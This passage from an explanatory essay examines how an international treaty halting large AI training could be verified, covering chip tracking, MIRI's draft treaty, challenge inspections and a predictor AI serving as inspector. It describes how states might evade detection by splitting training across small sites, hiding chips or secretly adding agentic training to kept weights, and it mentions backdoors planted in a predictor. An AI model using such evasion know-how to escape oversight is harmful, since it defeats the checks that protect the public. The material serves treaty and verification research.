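- The factory has far more cooling equipment than it should need, which is five times as likely if it hides a project as if it doesn't.
- It uses a large, constant amount of electricity, which is four times as likely.
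- Several AI engineers have moved to the nearest town and stopped publishing, which is three times as likely.

The odds start at 1 to 99. If the three clues are independent, the verifier can multiply the odds by 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, which gives 60 to 99, or a probability of about 38%.

However, the first two clues may have the same innocent explanation. A cryptocurrency mine needs a lot of cooling because it uses a lot of electricity, so once the verifier has seen the cooling equipment, the electricity records may add nothing. The odds then rise only by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15, and the probability is about 13%. A predictor like Scientist AI should avoid counting the same evidence twice, because "the factory is a cryptocurrency mine" would be one of the hypotheses it considers. This could help intelligence agencies a great deal when several of their reports come from the same source.

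The predictor could also recommend what to check next. Customs records would be informative, because a training cluster needs expensive high-speed network equipment that a mine does not. A thermal image would be nearly useless, because the two are equally hot. Suppose the verifier would find a shipment of such network equipment for 60% of secret projects and 5% of innocent sites. Finding one would raise the probability of a secret project from 13% to about 65%, and finding none would lower it to 6%.

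If an estimate of 38% is well calibrated, about two in five sites with that estimate have a secret project. That seems enough for a government to ask the other government for an explanation, point more satellites at the site, or request an inspection. It wouldn't justify sanctions, let alone an attack, because about three in five such sites would have none. Even an estimate of 65% would be weak grounds for punishment.

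With the same three independent clues, a government that started at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% would arrive at about 6%, and one that started at 5% would arrive at 76%. An inspection would settle their disagreement, which more calculation could not do.

Governments have begun to discuss such uses of AI for other weapons. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the system should produce leads for human analysts rather than verdicts. A state under suspicion should be told why and have time to reply in writing, because states are unlikely to accept the judgement of a system they can't examine.

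The article also warns that such a system may flag open countries too often. In 2025, 113 states submitted annual reports under the convention, but 74 did not make theirs public. A system that learned only from public reports would therefore mostly scrutinise the states with the least to hide. The search for data centres has the same problem, because it relies partly on building permits and company documents that only some countries publish. A well-designed predictor would take a country's secrecy into account, but it would then need an estimate of how suspicious secrecy is.

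### Why track chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips rather than searching for data centres, for three reasons. First, a state could probably hide a data centre with 5,000 chips, because it would need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Second, inspectors searching for buildings would have to investigate every data centre, although most have nothing to do with advanced AI and some run classified government networks that no state would want to open to inspectors. Third, very few companies can make AI chips, so inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

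If inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, a verifier only has to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Public research has already identified the owners of most advanced AI chips, but not where most of the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that hold only about 15% of all the chips, though Epoch AI was not trying to find every building.

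Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of them and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million chips would be plenty for a dangerous project.

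Governments could find chips more reliably than public researchers, because they can demand sales records from manufacturers and send people to count the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China in which both governments would use these methods. It quotes an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

A predictor would matter more for finding buildings than for tracking chips. A simple program can compare serial numbers, and inspectors can check a declared chip by looking at it. When tracking chips, a predictor would help most where records are incomplete. For example, if a company bought 5,000 chips but its only known building has a 1-megawatt grid connection, most of the chips must be somewhere else or switched off. The predictor could rank thousands of such discrepancies so that inspectors visit the most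 suspicious buyers first.

### Twenty small sites

Developers usually train their largest models in one or a few data centres, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would let a state spread its chips out. Scher and Thiergart imagine a training run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this cost 30% more than using a single site, a determined state could afford it. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, less power than the smallest data centre that Clymer's classifier could recognise.

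Splitting the project also gives the verifier twenty chances to find part of it. If each site has a 10% chance of being discovered and the chances are independent, the verifier has an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 3% chance for each site, this falls to 46%. But the chances won't be independent if the state uses the same disguise everywhere. Finding one site could also lead the verifier to the others through its suppliers, staff or network connections.

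Progress in AI makes the search harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that training a model with the same abilities takes about a third as much computation each year, and that each year's new chips do 1.6 times as much computation with the same power. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 120 megawatts today would need about 25 megawatts next year and 5 the year after. In less than two years, it would be too small for Clymer's classifier to detect, even if nobody split it up.

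An agreement could slow both trends. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. Better training methods are much harder to control, because a state can learn them from published research or develop its own. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two well-known language models, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need more chips to find out which ideas are useful.

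Restrictions on agents may be especially vulnerable to secret training. A state could start with a permitted or published model and add only the reinforcement learning needed to make it an agent. Scher and Thiergart point out that further training usually requires less computing power than the original training, so a limit designed to catch new large models could miss a site that turns existing ones into agents. A lower limit would cover more of these sites, but they would be smaller and harder to find.

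### How long a secret could last

How long a project can stay hidden depends largely on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have a 13% chance of staying secret for a year, and one with 50 people would have a 61% chance. The larger project would also have a 61% chance if it finished in three months. These numbers are invented, and a state that chooses its staff carefully and threatens their families might keep the true risk far lower. AI systems that can replace researchers would lower the risk further.

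The most detailed estimates come from the group behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes a competent effort that starts hiding chips a year before the agreement. If all of today's chips were equally powerful, that share would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the analysis still needs a lot of work.

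A secret project must hide its chips and then stay hidden while it trains a model. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10% chance of both remaining undetected and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. But this estimate assumes that the two governments carry out the rest of the plan, including strict inspections and a large, open AI programme that the secret project has to overtake.

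One reader objected that China could gain from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow American progress. The objection is fair if China would lose little when the project was discovered. A government may find a 10% chance of winning attractive if it expects only a diplomatic protest the other 90% of the time, but not if it expects to lose its declared data centres too.

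## A draft treaty that would halt the training of larger models

How much a government risks by cheating depends on the agreement it has signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full example. Its fifteen articles would bind the United States and China first, and other countries would join later. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

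The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train any AI, so it would prevent the training of large predictors as well as large agents.

### Three limits on training

The draft counts computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding two numbers. The times below assume the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| Operations | What the draft requires above this number | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
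|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Developers must report the run and get approval | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Nobody may train an existing model further | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Nobody may train any model | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

Developers already exceed the draft treaty's highest limit on training computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in mid-2025, took three times the limit to train, and by then about 30 models had taken more than ten times the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using all these models but couldn't improve them much.

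Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A predictor that could do this from the training plan would allow a rule that forbids dangerous models and permits harmless large ones. Governments could compare its forecasts with the results of hundreds of permitted runs, but those runs would all be small, and the forecasts that matter are about large runs, which the treaty would prohibit.

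For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must let inspectors see all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may only use techniques from an approved list. A predictor could estimate the probability that the code contains an unapproved technique. This would save the inspectors a lot of reading, but both would still have to approve the run.

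The two governments could also ban agentic training in every run above 10²² operations by leaving reinforcement learning on long tasks off the list. The list would not cover scaffolds, because the draft excludes methods, such as prompting, that leave a model's weights unchanged.

### Chips and research

The draft treaty would require governments to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only by the second year, long after the treaty's deadline. They also think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A predictor that works from sales records would be least reliable for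 smuggled chips.

At declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeated computations to check that nobody is training a large model. They could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than answering queries does. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator would have to switch them off. As in licensing, an output of "unknown" from a predictor would then be enough to stop the work.

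A predictor would be useful here mainly because it is fast. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the highest limit in an afternoon and reach 10²⁶ operations in twelve days. Human auditors who read a sample of last week's records might notice too late to stop the run, while a predictor that monitors the measurements continuously could alert them within minutes. Slow connections would prevent many such runs without anyone having to judge their purpose, but Scher himself has asked whether these limits would still work if researchers get better at training across separate groups of chips.

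The draft would also restrict research into better general training methods, training across many sites, and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because a single invention can undermine a cap on computation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of seven. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

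To check compliance, the two governments would interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points. A predictor could estimate from a project's papers and code whether research described as drug discovery is really about better general training methods. It would have much less evidence if a few people were working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers and publishing nothing.

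### Secret reports and short-notice inspections

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would carry out the checks. It would sit under an Executive Council of the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. One division of the technical body would collect declarations, reports from whistleblowers and intelligence from governments. A predictor could combine this kind of evidence, but its weakness is that governments choose what to send. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft encourages countries to contribute to verification but doesn't oblige them to.

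A bigger obstacle is that the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. An American agency with a source inside a secret Chinese project would be very unlikely to submit a report that Beijing would also read. An AI inspector in a sealed computer might help, because it could read such reports from both sides and release only a probability for each suspected site. The two governments would have to change the draft to allow this, and each would have to trust that the other hadn't given the inspector false reports.

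A government can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice, if the evidence against a site is credible. The country where the site is must open it within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

A predictor could make those 20 visits count for much more. Suppose a country has 1,000 suspicious buildings, and ten of them hide chips. If inspectors picked 20 at random, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Now suppose a predictor flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags 50 of the others. Inspectors who picked 20 of the 58 flagged buildings would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. (These numbers are invented, and a disguise that fooled the predictor everywhere would spoil them.)

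But an inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of their own sites. In a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article X* requires only a majority. A majority of two members is still both of them, so the change would matter only in a larger Council.

Past treaties suggest that a formal right to inspect may achieve little. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A predictor could trigger inspections, for example whenever it estimates the probability of a hidden cluster at above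 30%. Governments would have to agree on that threshold beforehand and give up their veto over inspections, which is probably harder than building the predictor.

### After a violation

A government that suspects another of a violation must ask it for an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can order more monitoring, demand that the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. These decisions also require a consensus, so a measure against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

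The draft treaty lets a single government act when it has "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the government should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

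The draft doesn't define how strong credible evidence has to be. A predictor could estimate the probability that a suspected project is real, but governments would still have to decide what probability justifies an attack. Suppose a government thinks that ignoring a real project would be 20 times as bad as bombing an innocent data centre. It should attack whenever the probability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, and at that level 20 out of 21 strikes would hit innocent sites. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept even weaker evidence.

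A predictor could also forecast whether sanctions would be enough, and later estimate whether the forbidden work has stopped. Neither would do much about the central difficulty, which is that bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The threat of force may therefore deter weaker states far more than these two, which are the most likely to build superintelligence.

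### Building the predictor under a cap

To check an agent reliably, a predictor may have to be about as capable as the agent, and the strongest agents already exceed the draft's cap. It isn't clear how much computation a design like Scientist AI would need. If it needed as much as the 30 largest models of 2025, it would exceed the limit more than tenfold. At the usual rate of progress, better methods would save that much in about two years, but the draft forbids most of the research behind such savings. LawZero's training method would also have to get onto the approved list. Because the method is a new way to train a general-purpose system, the technical body might class LawZero's work as restricted research.

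One option is to build the predictor before the treaty starts. The treaty would then need no exemption that someone could abuse, because the draft lets people go on using existing models. But Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because inspectors would then have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Waiting would also give chips more time to spread and governments more time to build secret facilities. Meanwhile, the predictor would have to catch up with agents that kept improving. After the treaty started, it could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training, which is 1% of the computation used to train a 10²⁵-operation model, so an agent trained in secret might eventually surpass it.

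Governments could instead exempt a project they run together. The draft already lets the head of the technical body permit runs above the cap for safety evaluations, medical technology and other work that he or she considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. Both countries would see how the predictor was trained, which would make a backdoor harder to plant. However, the project might produce the most capable model in the world, and anyone who copied its weights could try to build the kind of agent the treaty was meant to prevent. Inspectors would also have to guard the project before they had the predictor, so the treaty would have to work reasonably well without it.

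Scher and colleagues would probably resist such an exemption. They reject plans that rely on a joint global project instead of a halt, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make advanced AI safe. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, but only alongside others, such as a safety research field with years of success. LawZero would have to persuade them that a very capable predictor is fundamentally different from other advanced AI, and LawZero's safety theorem rests on too many untested assumptions to show this.

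The remaining option is to use existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and governments could put one of these in a sealed computer as soon as the treaty took effect. The draft would stop legal agents from improving too, so only a secret project could overtake this inspector, whereas without the halt ordinary agents would soon do so. Existing models deserve less trust than an ideal predictor, but they still seem the best place to start. Governments could consider a joint project later if they had reason to think a secret agent was surpassing the existing models.

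### Banning only agents

Governments might prefer a narrower ban that covers agents but not predictors, because they would give up less and the predictor would need no exemption. But inspectors could no longer enforce the rule by counting operations, because somebody would have to judge the purpose of every large training run.

Inspectors would then have to guard the finished predictors, because an owner can turn one into an agent with a scaffold or further training. How much training this takes is unclear, but the table gives an idea of how much could go unnoticed. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do 10²³ operations of further training in 73 days. That is the most further training that the draft allows anyone, and ten times the threshold at which a developer has to report it.

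A narrower ban would therefore need strict rules about who may hold a predictor. The most capable predictors could stay in declared data centres, where customers could query them but never receive the weights. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets countries without nuclear weapons run reactors if they accept inspections. Such rules could restrain companies, which need customers and would find it hard to sell a forbidden agent openly.

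A ban on agents alone would work less well against a government that secretly kept a copy of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, fits on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. The government would already have done the large training run, the most visible part of the work, legally and under inspection. It would only have to hide the chips used to turn the model into an agent and run it. The ban would probably be enforceable against most businesses but not against a determined state, unless inspectors could keep the weights from leaving the data centre.

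### Verification without predictors

None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for an AI inspector, but Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it soon.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues also find that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train large models across many small sites, that better methods quickly reduce the need for chips, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties have to cover that work too.

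Their results differ by type of agreement. Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre for analysing secrets. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

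This is strong evidence against the claim that restrictions on AI can't be verified without a predictor. It is weaker evidence when the restrictions are on agents, because a rule about computation is easier to check than a rule about purpose. Five years is also a long time for governments that want to stop superintelligence soon.

A predictor could still make verification cheaper. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't hire enough of these engineers could use a predictor for the first reading and keep its few experts for the difficult cases. Fewer foreign experts would then see a country's secrets, which might also make the country more willing to accept inspections.

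### What the United States and China have agreed

The draft needs the consent of the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

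MIRI imagines the two countries approaching a treaty in stages. They would first make joint promises, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test verification together. The warning channel belongs to the second stage. The remarks reported in The Straits Times include no limits on training, no inspections and no AI-assisted verification. President Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

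The exchange on testing is the most obvious place to use a predictor. American and Chinese experts could take a published model, hide a forbidden behaviour in some copies, and measure how often the same predictor finds the altered ones. Because the model is already public, neither government would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn how far they could trust the predictor's answers.
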